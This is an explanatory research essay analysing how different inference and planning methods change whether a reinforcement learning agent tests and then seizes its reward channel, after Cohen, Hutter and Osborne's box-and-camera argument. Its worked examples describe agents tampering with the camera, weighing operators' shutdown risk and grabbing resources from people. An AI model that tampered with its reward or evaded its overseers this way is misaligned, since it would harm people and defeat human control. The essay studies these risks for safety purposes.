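# How approximate inference changes an agent's handling of rival hypotheses about its reward

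## Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from a score, called its reward. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, learns how its rewards depend on its actions, and chooses further actions to collect as much reward as it can. Designers try to ensure that high reward goes with the results they want.

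Reward has to reach the agent through physical equipment, so an agent that models the origin of its rewards can attribute them either to the results they are meant to reflect or to the equipment itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that, under certain assumptions, an idealized agent would consider both explanations possible, run an experiment to decide between them, and end by taking control of the equipment. Their agent updates its probabilities exactly, which no working system can do in a rich environment. Working systems may instead keep a single best model of the world, a simplified probability distribution over models, or a handful of separately trained models. Each of these approximations could change whether the agent holds both explanations and what it does about them.

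### How a Bayesian agent learns

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, already had the rules of Go and only needed to find good moves. Nobody has comparable code for the real world, so an agent that acts there must learn what its actions lead to. Each hypothesis about this is a world model, a function that takes the whole history and the next action and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

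In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) write ν for a world model and w(ν) for its prior, the probability the agent gives the model before seeing any data. The priors sum to 1. After each step, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had given to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. The rescaled weights are the posterior.

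With only two models, A and B, it is easier to work in odds:

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

Suppose models A and B start out equally probable, and a reward arrives to which A had given probability 0.9 and B 0.3. The odds move to 3 to 1 in favour of A. A second reward of the same kind moves them to 9 to 1. If both models had given the reward the same probability, the fraction would be 1 and the odds would not change. A model with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

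Beliefs then feed into planning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in the light of whatever has happened so far. Each world model implies a value for each policy, which Cohen and Hutter define as

value = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The factor at the front keeps the value between 0 and 1 when every reward lies in that range. An exact Bayesian agent averages a policy's value over all its models, weighted by the posterior, and follows the policy with the highest average. Because a policy includes what to do after each possible observation, the average already counts whatever the agent stands to learn along the way.

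The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because exploring raises its expected reward, averaged over its hypotheses, when the information is expected to lead to more reward later. Exploring stops being worthwhile once the agent is sure enough of its surroundings. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but it serves as the standard for judging approximations.

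### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the paper's central example at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The example imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so the example avoids the usual worry about badly measured goals. The designers want an agent to increase the number, so they point a camera at the display, run character-recognition software on the picture, and give the agent the resulting number as its reward.

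Two world models now fit the agent's record. On the world-state hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box, so it tracks how good the world is. On the signal hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera reads. The paper labels these models μ-dist and μ-prox, for "distal" (far from the agent's own computation) and "proximal" (near to it). Other models could equate reward with the number that travels down the wire behind the camera, or with the value in some memory cell, but these are versions of the signal hypothesis, and two models are enough to show the difficulty.

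Suppose the equipment has worked properly for a thousand steps. At one of them, the box displayed 0.62, the camera read 0.62, and the agent received a reward of 0.62. Both hypotheses predicted that reward. The same holds at the other 999 steps, so the fraction in the odds formula is 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times. An agent that began at 10 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis is still at 10 to 1, and a million more steps of the same kind would leave it there. The agent may have learned a great deal about how to raise the number without learning anything about which hypothesis is correct.

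If the camera malfunctions and reads 0.62 as 0.82, and the agent has another way to tell what the display showed, the two hypotheses predict different rewards and the signal hypothesis gains support. An agent with a wide choice of actions can test the hypotheses without waiting for a malfunction. In Cohen's version, it puts a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. If the paper shows 1 while the display shows 0.4, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The camera reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which rules out the world-state hypothesis.

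Objects can come between the box and the camera, but reward can reach the agent only through the channel, so no result of the test could count against the hypothesis that the channel is all there is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain this by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. They write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied the designers, and that "no observation can refute that".

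The world-state hypothesis can survive the test with an exception: reward is the number on the box, except when paper covers the lens. But the amended model also predicts a reward of 1 whenever a paper marked 1 covers the lens, so an agent that maximizes reward will still cover the lens instead of behaving as the designers wanted.

The podcast's hosts suggested that the designers could hold up slips of paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this requires its own signal, perhaps a button, and that the signal hypothesis can be revised to include it. Reward would then be what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, a slightly longer hypothesis that is still consistent with everything the agent has observed. He allowed that enough measures like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for an agent ever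 to adopt, and said he would be interested to see people find out whether that is a reasonable approach.

An older theorem shows that the agent's position could be worse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward in each state of the world from the reward the agent observes there, and uses a "corruption function" to map the first to the second. For any true reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, and any corruption function C, we can replace R with 1 − R and replace C with a function that flips its input before applying C. The two flips cancel, so the agent observes the same reward in every state and no experiment can tell the two worlds apart, although the best states have become the worst. By the theorem, if the agent has to allow for every possible R and C, any policy's worst-case shortfall in true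 reward is at least half the largest worst-case shortfall of any policy. In the paper's example, a house robot gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot cannot know whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

In that setting the agent never receives the true reward, and hypotheses about it can differ in ways that no observation would reveal. The box and camera hypotheses are easier to test because both are about the reward the agent does receive. An experiment can decide between them, and the agent is dangerous because such an experiment is possible.

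Once the agent has settled on the signal hypothesis, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, whatever happens to the world. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular version of the argument, points out that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". People also need energy, for example to grow food, and the agent's plan has no natural point at which it would have enough.

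*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of behaviour reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. The slip of paper is a case where the agent interferes with the information going into the reward function but not with the function itself. The paper distinguishes tampering from "gaming" a badly chosen score. The stock example of gaming is a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Cohen makes a similar distinction in the interview. To him, "gaming" suggests that a more careful specification would have fixed the problem, but the magic box is correct by stipulation, and the problem arises because its number has to be delivered by physical means.

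### The six assumptions

The conclusion follows only if six things are true of the agent and its situation. In plain words:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it costs to learn something against what the knowledge would bring.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.
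4. A test that separates the two hypotheses exists and costs little.
5. Seizing the signal, in the sense of taking lasting control of the reward channel, is possible for an agent with enough kinds of action open to it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Approximate inference could break assumptions 1 to 4, which all depend on what the agent's models contain or how it uses them. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern the physical world and the people who would want the reward channel back. Approximation affects them only to the extent that it makes the agent less capable overall.

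Cohen bases his case for hypothesis generation on tasks whose goal is unclear at the start. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the early runs working out what brings reward, and it could then easily go on to model reward's physical source. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he says that if people can work out some possible answers to how rewards depend on actions, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too. Some researchers deny that trained agents represent reward in this way. Even if they are wrong about agents in general, a particular approximation may use a family of models in which nothing corresponds to a camera.

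Of the assumptions, the one about bias depends most on the setting. For a program that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far shorter description than the signal hypothesis, "there is a planet with a computer on it, the computer is simulating a chess game, and reward comes when it scores the game as won". AIXI's prior makes longer descriptions exponentially less likely. If each extra binary digit halves a model's prior weight, ten extra digits make the signal hypothesis about 1,000 times less likely than the chess hypothesis, and twenty make it about a million times less likely. Cohen accepts that a chess program would never test the signal hypothesis. An agent whose work already requires it to understand computers, cameras and buildings has most of the parts of that hypothesis already, so it needs little extra description to assemble them. The assumption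 is weak, because it requires only that the signal hypothesis be likely enough to be worth testing. But an approximation can introduce a bias that the designers never chose and that the exact prior did not have.

Whether a rational agent should test the two hypotheses depends on their relative probability and on the stakes. Cohen says the agent should not bother with a test if one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and it cares about only the next five rewards. The test is worthwhile if the two are comparably plausible, a long future lies ahead and testing takes few resources. He also stresses that an advanced agent need not reason this way. He has designed a pessimistic agent that instead judges each plan by the worst case among its more probable models. He expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that do weigh information rationally unless someone sets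 out to prevent it, but an approximation adopted only to save computing time could unintentionally make that forecast wrong.

An agent that cares only about the next few rewards gives up a large share of their total value when it spends one step on an experiment. An agent with a long horizon gives up very little by spending the same step. In both cases, the agent's decision depends on the loss its own models predict before it has tried anything similar. If those models predict badly for untried actions, the agent may expect the test with the slip of paper to be ruinous, or to sacrifice no reward at all.

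The argument is conditional and does not rest on any experiment. Cohen describes it as pushing the uncertainty about how things will go into the assumptions, though he thinks the outcome is likely in practice. He also finds it plausible, though not particularly likely, that agents advanced enough for the argument to apply are another eighty years away. The step about ordinary operation is the firmest because it is arithmetic. The assumption about bias is probably the step most vulnerable to a change in the method of inference, since Cohen supports it with contrasting examples but no measurements.

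### Where approximation enters

An approximation can change which hypotheses the agent's model contains, how much weight each one gets, and how the planner uses those weights. The attempts to make AIXI practical that Genewein and colleagues survey affect all three. Some theorists restrict the class of hypotheses until the calculation becomes computable. Another approach is to train one large network to predict what comes next, hoping that its predictions will approach those of the full Bayesian mixture. A general agent then still needs explicit planning on top of the predictor, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much of that planning the software around today's models provides.

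Leaving a hypothesis out is the most drastic of these changes. An agent whose models cannot represent the camera gives the signal hypothesis zero weight, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Even if the slip of paper fell across the lens by accident, the agent would have to attribute the surprising reward to something else.

In the box-and-camera case, normal operation provides no evidence for either hypothesis over the other, so exact inference leaves their odds at the prior value. If an approximate agent's odds drift during normal operation, the approximation is the cause. The drift might be hard to detect, because a large predictive network doesn't store an explicit list of hypotheses and their probabilities. An observer would have to infer the odds from the network's predictions about situations in which the box and the camera disagree.

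The choice of planner can also affect what the agent does when the weights are exactly right. One planner averages over both hypotheses and accounts for the agent knowing more after the test and being able to choose its later actions accordingly. For this planner the test has a value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Another planner uses the same hypotheses and weights but compares plans as though the agent's beliefs would never change. It counts the reward expected while the slip of paper is in place, but gives no value to what the agent would find out. Two agents could therefore both correctly give the hypotheses even odds and still differ on whether the test is worth running.

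## What an agent with exact beliefs would do

Whether a test is worth running depends on the losses, gains and probabilities involved. This example uses invented numbers for all three, chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

### Four plans for a hundred steps

The agent acts for 100 steps and values reward equally at every step. It assigns probability p to the signal hypothesis and 1 − p to the world-state hypothesis. It can choose among four plans.

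The agent can work at the task the designers set, which yields a reward of 0.8 per step on both hypotheses, since they predict the same rewards in normal operation. It can take control of the signal by fixing a 1 in front of the camera and dropping the task. This yields 1 per step if reward is what the camera reads (the signal hypothesis), but 0.2 if reward is the number on the box (the world-state hypothesis), because that number falls once the agent stops working. The agent can also split its effort between the camera and the task, which yields 0.95 per step on the signal hypothesis and 0.7 on the world-state hypothesis.

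The fourth plan starts with a one-step test in which the agent holds up a slip of paper marked 1. It receives 1 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0.5 if the world-state hypothesis is true, since the task goes less well while the agent is busy with the paper. The agent then knows which hypothesis is true, and it spends the other 99 steps seizing if it is the signal hypothesis or working if it is the world-state hypothesis.

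| Plan | Reward per step if the signal hypothesis is true | Reward per step if the world-state hypothesis is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Seize | 1 | 0.2 | 20 + 80p |
| Split | 0.95 | 0.7 | 70 + 25p |
| Test first | 1, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.8 | 79.7 + 20.3p |

Each total is the average of the 100-step rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Seizing, for instance, gives 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p. Testing first gives 1 + 99 × 1 = 100 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0.5 + 99 × 0.8 = 79.7 if it is false. The weighted average is 100p + 79.7(1 − p) = 79.7 + 20.3p.

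Testing first beats working when 20.3p is more than 0.3, that is, when p is above about 1.5%. It also beats splitting at every value of p, and it beats seizing at every value short of certainty. An agent 99% sure of the signal hypothesis does slightly better by testing first (99.8) than by seizing straight away (99.2), because spending one step on the test avoids a small chance of wasting the other 99 steps.

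The example requires an agent that chooses splitting to set it up at the start and keep it for all 100 steps. Otherwise, the agent could split for one step, learn from the reward of 0.95 or 0.7 which hypothesis was true, and then reconsider. It would lose less reward this way than by testing with the slip of paper. Seizing needs no such restriction, because seizing for one step as a test would lose 0.6 on the world-state hypothesis, twice as much as using the slip.

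Here p is the agent's belief, not the actual chance of a particular test result. The agent expects to go back to work after the test with probability 1 − p, but anyone who knows that reward arrives only through the camera can predict that it will go on to seize the signal. The designers therefore lose the agent's work once p passes 1.5%. An agent with p at 1% works for all 100 steps, while one at 2% tests at the first step and never works again.

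### What the answer is worth

In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) choose a learning agent's actions using the value of information, an idea from the decision theorist Ronald Howard.

If the agent were told the truth before the first step, without losing any reward, it would earn 100 with probability p and 80 with probability 1 − p. The average is 80 + 20p, or 82 at p = 0.1. If it had to choose a lasting plan on its present beliefs, it would work and earn 80, so the value of the information is 2. Using the slip of paper gives the agent the same information but reduces its reward by 0.3 if the world-state hypothesis is true. The expected loss is therefore 0.27, which leaves a net gain of 1.73. At p = 0.01, the information is worth 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.297, so the agent doesn't use the paper.

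Dearden and colleagues point out that knowledge which leaves the agent's policy unchanged adds nothing to its future rewards. Suppose the only evidence available were a blurred video frame that would move p from 0.1 to either 0.3 or 0.03. The agent would work in both cases, so it would give up no reward to see the frame. In the example, information is worth most at p = 0.4, where it is worth 8. Working and splitting look equally good there on present beliefs, and either answer would lead the agent to a clearly better plan.

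The threshold can be written in a general form. Let c be what the test costs if the world-state hypothesis is true, and g what it gains if the signal hypothesis is true, both compared with working throughout. The test is worthwhile when the expected gain p × g exceeds the expected cost (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c ÷ (c + g)

With c = 0.3 and g = 20, the formula again gives 0.3 ÷ 20.3. It assumes that the test is conclusive and that the agent would otherwise work.

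A long horizon lowers the threshold because the agent gives up reward for the test once and collects the gain at every later step. Each step of seizing brings 0.2 more than a step of working if the signal hypothesis is true, so over T steps g is 0.2 × T while c stays at 0.3. The threshold is 23% for an agent with five steps left, 1.5% for one with a hundred and 0.15% for one with a thousand. At Cohen's odds of a billion to one, the agent would need a horizon of about 1.5 billion steps, or 48 years at one step a second, for the test to be worthwhile.

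Discounting has the same effect as a limited horizon. The four totals in the table also hold exactly for an agent that runs forever but multiplies each successive reward by a further 0.99, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … equals 100.

The expected loss from the test matters as much as the horizon. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its operators will see the paper and switch it off, after which it earns nothing. The test now loses 1.09 on the world-state hypothesis and gains 19.01 on the signal hypothesis, so the threshold rises from 1.5% to 5.4%. If the agent puts the risk at 10%, the threshold for preferring the test to working is 45%, and at that level of belief splitting earns more than either. The assumption that a test "costs little" therefore has to cover other people's reactions as well as the reward lost while the paper is up.

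A long horizon does not encourage testing when the loss from a test also lasts. Aslanides (2016) demonstrated this in *AIXIJS* with a Bayesian agent in a small grid world. The agent started in a corner and gave a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap, and 1 point a step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation. In the formula, c and g both grow with the number of steps left, so their ratio hardly changes. The agent updated its beliefs and weighed information correctly, but its prior kept it from collecting the evidence that would have corrected that prior.

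### Planning through one's own learning

A planner can value a test only by working out what it would do after each possible result. The standard framework for this starts from the Markov decision process, which models an environment as a set of states, with fixed probabilities for how each action moves the agent between them and what reward it brings. When the agent does not know those probabilities, theorists turn the problem into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define each state of this process as the agent's physical state paired with the full history of what it has observed. The history determines the agent's posterior, so a change in its beliefs becomes a move between states, which an ordinary planning method can take into account.

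In the example, the agent starts with belief p and 100 steps left. If it holds up the paper, it moves to a state with 99 steps left, where it is certain of the signal hypothesis with probability p and of the world-state hypothesis with probability 1 − p. The planner solves these later states first. The best plan is to seize, worth 99, if the agent is certain of the signal hypothesis, and to work, worth 79.2, if it is certain of the world-state hypothesis. The planner adds the reward for the test step to each value and takes the average weighted by probability, which gives 79.7 + 20.3p as the value of holding up the paper. These probabilities come entirely from the agent's ignorance, since the equipment is wired one way or the other.

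A policy that maximizes expected reward in this enlarged problem is called Bayes-optimal, and in the words of Lidayan and colleagues it must "plan through its own learning". Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. The weed is usually the best food, but there is a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush is better. Going to look uses energy and means missing a meal. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to later rewards, it should go and look, because it can stay if the bush has food and return for good if the bush is empty. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it should eat where it is.

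*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing driver on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the surface is, and accepts a slower first run.

A Bayes-optimal agent can remain wrong indefinitely. Lidayan and colleagues note that it does not always settle on the best policy for its environment, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward. For example, the agent with p = 0.01 forgoes 20 points of reward if the signal hypothesis is true, even though it chose correctly given its beliefs.

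Few agents can carry out this calculation in full. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the number of belief states a planner must consider grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, so exact search is practical only over very short horizons. Approximate planners differ in whether they account for the value of a test.

One that keeps it is the method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). The planner runs many imagined futures before it acts. For each one, it draws a single model from the posterior and uses that model to the end, without applying Bayes' rule along the way. Suppose 1,000 imagined futures begin with the slip of paper, at p = 0.1. In about 100 of them, the drawn model is the signal hypothesis and the slip brings a reward of 1. In the other 900 or so, it brings 0.5. The planner keeps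 separate records for futures that have begun differently, so its records after a reward of 1 come only from the signal hypothesis and favour seizing, while its records after 0.5 favour working. The average over both sets of records approaches the correct value of testing first. The paper proves that the method converges on the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of imagined futures grows without limit.

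A shorter calculation can leave the test out of the agent's plan. Dearden and colleagues proposed scoring each action by its expected value plus a bonus equal to the expected gain from learning the action's exact value. To find the expected value, the planner solves each possible model separately and averages the results, as though the agent would know the true model from the next step on.

Applied to the example at p = 0.1, this gives working a score of 83.54 and picking up the slip of paper 83.53, so the agent works. It would pick up the paper only once p passed 0.2, more than thirteen times the correct threshold. The error comes from the bonus of 1.56 for working. Dearden and colleagues describe their bonus as an upper bound on what the agent could learn from an action over one step, and here the bound is far too high because the agent learns nothing about the two hypotheses by working.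 The margin is tiny and other figures could reverse it, but the example shows how an agent with exact beliefs and a deliberate allowance for information can still pass up a test that would increase its expected reward.

Aslanides found a related puzzle when running a Bayesian reward-maximizer in a 10 × 10 maze with one hidden reward dispenser. The agent kept an exact posterior over the dispenser's location and planned six steps ahead by sampling imagined futures, but it earned less reward than two agents that ignored reward and looked only for unpredictable events. Those two agents ended up at the dispenser because it was the only unpredictable thing in the maze, but the Bayesian agent should have done at least as well. It still earned less when it sampled more futures. Aslanides did not explain the result but acknowledged that the planning code might contain a bug. Until someone finds the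 cause, the result is weak evidence about Bayesian agents, though it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with an exact posterior will explore well.

### Averaging without expecting to learn

The next planner has exactly the same beliefs and differs only in how it chooses. It averages over both hypotheses without expecting to learn, and compares three lasting plans: working (valued at 80), splitting (70 + 25p) and seizing (20 + 80p).

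The agent works when its belief p is below 0.4, splits when p is between 0.4 and about 0.91, and seizes when p is higher. Splitting is better than working when 25p exceeds 10, and seizing is better than splitting when 55p exceeds 50.

Adding the slip of paper to the planner's options changes almost nothing. At p = 0.1 the planner expects a reward of 0.55 from a step with the paper up and 0.8 from a step of work, so using the paper would lose 0.25 with no compensating gain. Above p = 0.91 the paper would have a slightly higher expected reward than seizing over a single step, but by then the planner is about to seize anyway.

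At p = 0.1 this agent works for all 100 steps, as its designers wanted, and finishes with the belief it started with. Its posterior is exactly right throughout. An observer who inspected it would find that it gives the signal hypothesis a 10% probability, almost seven times the level at which a Bayes-optimal agent would test.

At p = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent tests, and would return to full-time work if the result favoured the world-state hypothesis. The averaging agent starts splitting its time immediately, so it interferes with the camera without checking whether that helps. A planner that ignores learning needs a much higher p before it tampers, but above that level it tampers without testing first, so treating it as safe in general would be unwise.

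Lidayan and colleagues observe that common reinforcement learning algorithms do not account for the value of information by themselves, so researchers add bonuses for novelty, surprise or information gained. Designers of ordinary systems have a practical reason to add them, since an agent that never explores often fails at its task. Such a bonus can lead the agent to run the test after all.

One bit is the information provided by the result of a fair coin toss. At p = 0.1, the slip of paper provides 0.47 bits on average. The averaging planner loses 0.25 points of reward by holding it up, so any bonus above about 0.53 points per bit outweighs this loss. Once the reward of 1 arrives, p jumps to 1, and the same planner chooses to seize.

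An agent with such a bonus may also test when a Bayes-optimal agent would not. The bonus rewards the agent for information whether or not it can use it, so some curious agents have become stuck watching a television that changes channels at random. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that prevents higher future returns. At p = 0.01 the Bayes-optimal agent leaves the paper alone, but a bonus of about 1.2 points per bit would be enough to change its choice.

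### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling is another way to act on an exact posterior. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior probability, and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were certainly true. It then updates its posterior on the result and later draws again. The method goes back to the pathologist William Thompson. The Conversation recounts that he asked in 1933 how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to successive patients to cure the most.

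Suppose p = 0.1 and the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step. In nine draws out of ten it gets the world-state hypothesis and works. The reward of 0.8 fits both hypotheses, so p is still 0.1 at the next draw. In one draw out of ten it gets the signal hypothesis and starts to seize. The reward is then 1 or 0.2, and either value shows which hypothesis is true. The agent has therefore tested the hypotheses, though its calculation gave no weight to what it might learn.

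The chance that the agent never draws the signal hypothesis in n draws is 0.9^n. After 22 draws this is just below 10%, so the agent has about a 90% chance of having tested by then.

This accidental testing earns reward fairly well. The agent's expected total is about 81.3, compared with 81.7 for testing first and 80 for working throughout. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent works for nine steps on average before it draws that hypothesis, and gives up 0.2 at each step. If the hypothesis is false, the agent loses 0.6 on a single failed attempt to seize.

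Thompson sampling can also be the less cautious method, because it draws hypotheses at random without accounting for whether a test is worthwhile. At p = 0.01 the Bayes-optimal agent works for all 100 steps. The sampler has a 63% chance of drawing the signal hypothesis at least once in that time, and its expected total falls to 79.7. If designers had lowered the agent's belief in the signal hypothesis below the threshold for testing, switching to Thompson sampling would undo much of that gain.

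The results depend heavily on how often the agent draws a hypothesis. In the version Aslanides implemented, the agent keeps each hypothesis for as many steps as it plans ahead. If the agent in the example kept each draw for ten steps, it would make only ten draws, and at p = 0.1 it would have a 65% chance of trying the signal hypothesis at least once. It would lose 6 points on a mistaken attempt to seize, instead of 0.6, because it would keep acting on the hypothesis after the evidence had refuted it.

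Aslanides saw this kind of overcommitment in the maze. The agent would act for 10 to 15 steps as though one particular square held the dispenser, although four steps on a square were enough to rule it out with 99% confidence. In 50 runs, the agent never found the dispenser before step 50. This was partly because the planner could not plan a route to a square beyond its horizon.

A Thompson sampler cannot choose certain tests. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent which acts on one sampled model at a time "cannot explicitly select actions which only provide information". *Knowledge is reward* (2021) is more precise, stating that such an agent cannot learn to take an action that is not optimal in any environment it considers possible.

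In the example, the slip of paper and seizing both pay 1 on the signal hypothesis, so an agent that has drawn that hypothesis might use either. If the slip paid 0.95, the sampler would never use it, whichever hypothesis it drew, and would test only by starting to seize. The change would barely affect the Bayes-optimal agent, whose threshold would still round to 1.5%. The sampler would also never split, because splitting is second best on both hypotheses and only a planner that weighs the two together would choose it.

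These agents all start from the same exact posterior but differ in whether and why they test the hypotheses. Keeping both hypotheses is therefore separate from having an incentive to test them, and changing the inference method can remove one without removing the other.

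## Whether the agent's model contains both hypotheses

The worked example gave its agents both hypotheses. A learning system has to build its own from the variables and functions in its model, and it may never build one of the two. No method of inference can supply the missing hypothesis, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some.

### How a model leaves a hypothesis out

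Designers often narrow a model on purpose. *Inductive Biases in Theory-Based Reinforcement Learning* discusses agents that learn video games using models made of objects and the relations between them, and reports that this restriction makes learning dramatically more efficient. The restriction also limits what such an agent can believe about reward. An agent whose possible rules all concern characters, walls and coins can consider "touching a coin gives a point" but not "reward is the value in the console's memory", because its models have no term for a console.

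Neural networks narrow the class less visibly. A typical network compresses each observation into a list of internal numbers, called features, and computes its predictions from them, so two situations with identical features get identical predictions. Suppose a network receives both the number on the box and the number the camera reads for a thousand steps of normal operation, and the two always agree. A single feature then predicts reward perfectly, and keeping a second would not improve accuracy. If the network keeps only one, it can express only the world-state hypothesis when that feature tracks the box, or only the signal hypothesis when it tracks the camera reading. In the second case, the network cannot represent the goal the designers intended.

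A preference for simple functions usually makes a hypothesis unlikely without removing it. Under a prior that halves with each extra binary digit of description, a signal hypothesis 150 digits longer than its rival has a relative weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a positive value this small, so the computer rounds the weight to zero. Programmers can avoid the rounding by storing logarithms, but a hard limit on model size also removes every hypothesis that exceeds it, and changing the number format does not restore those hypotheses.

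A model class excludes the signal hypothesis only if no model in it makes the relevant predictions, so the lack of a part labelled "camera" is not enough. An agent with no concept of a camera might still represent the rule "reward is 1 whenever a white rectangle marked 1 hangs in front of the box". Once it had learned that rule, it would put up the paper and collect the same reward as an agent that understood the optics.

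Cohen's chess program, which has only ever observed chess boards, is the clearest example of an agent in an environment too limited to suggest the hypothesis. In the *Hear This Idea* interview, Cohen adds that such a program would struggle to test the hypothesis, because its only actions are chess moves. It would have to find a pattern of pawn moves that sent a message to the people watching.

An agent that works in the physical world already has most of the parts of the signal hypothesis. Cohen also expects developers to build many advanced agents on top of pretrained world models, as they now build on pretrained language models. Such a model would already represent cameras and computers, so the signal hypothesis would only have to specify one of them. If a model stores about a million concepts and its descriptions of them are all the same length, specifying any one takes about 20 bits.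 "The number on the box" and "the number the camera reads" then have descriptions of equal length, and the world-state hypothesis loses the advantage it had in the chess program. This is only a rough picture, because real models won't describe every concept with the same number of bits.

### Zero weight and small weight

An agent that gives the signal hypothesis a small weight can behave for a long time exactly like one that gives it none. In the example, an agent that gives it a weight of 1% and an agent that gives it zero both work for all 100 steps. They would respond differently to evidence and to a longer horizon.

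Suppose the equipment sometimes glitches, and each glitch is nine times as probable under the signal hypothesis as under the world-state hypothesis. An agent that starts at a million to one against the signal hypothesis is at roughly two to one against after six glitches, and nearly five to one in favour after seven. If it starts at a billion to one against, it needs ten glitches to pass even odds. If it gives the signal hypothesis a prior probability of zero, the probability stays at zero however many glitches it sees.

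A longer horizon lowers the weight at which testing becomes worthwhile, and any positive weight is enough if the horizon is long enough. With the example's figures, a weight of one in a million requires a horizon of about 1.5 million steps. If the weight is zero, the test is not worthwhile at any horizon.

The agent cannot tell from its posterior that its model class is missing a hypothesis. Suppose the class contains only the world-state hypothesis with an allowance for random errors, and this model gives each glitch a probability of 0.1. Ten glitches then have a joint probability of one in ten billion, but when the agent rescales its weights to sum to 1, this model's weight returns to 100%. An engineer who had recorded the joint probability before the rescaling would know that the class was inadequate, but not which hypothesis was missing.

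If the agent's model class excludes the signal hypothesis, that hypothesis has zero weight, and further evidence cannot raise it. For designers who fear the hypothesis, this is safer than a small weight, which evidence could increase, but the protection lasts only while the class stays the same. Retraining the features or installing a larger pretrained model changes the class, and the hypothesis may then appear with substantial weight.

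### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Some researchers object to an earlier step in the argument, doubting that a trained agent's choices depend on any hypothesis about reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Alex Turner defends his 2022 position on policy-gradient training, in which an algorithm adjusts a network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

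On this view, reward strengthens the computation that produced the rewarded action. Suppose a cleaning robot detects a cup on the floor, picks it up and receives a reward. The update strengthens the connection in its network between detecting cups and picking them up. It does not add a calculation about reward if the network was not already making one. By the time the network can represent the reward channel, the robot may have a settled tendency to collect cups and no reason to prefer the channel to the cups. One of the *Hear This Idea* hosts compared this to breeding from the best performer in a litter of ten puppies, where no dog has to learn that anyone is selecting.

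Cohen agrees that an advanced agent will probably entertain the world-state hypothesis, and he thinks earlier arguments about AI risk went wrong by overlooking it. But he objects that the critics move from "the agent will probably entertain this hypothesis" to "the agent will entertain only this hypothesis". Even an agent that gives 95% probability to the world-state hypothesis, and might look to any observer as if it simply cares about its task, would hold up the slip of paper at the first step of the 100-step example.

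He also thinks part of the dispute is about vocabulary. In the interview he treats "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" as two descriptions of the same agent. He prefers the second because it shows how large a built-in bias the agent would need. He suggests avoiding the word "reward". An agent dropped into unfamiliar games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and that observation reaches it through equipment. In his example, an assistant that has come to aim at hearing users say things like "perfect, that's great" could discover that it can interfere with what its microphone picks up, even without a concept of numerical reward.

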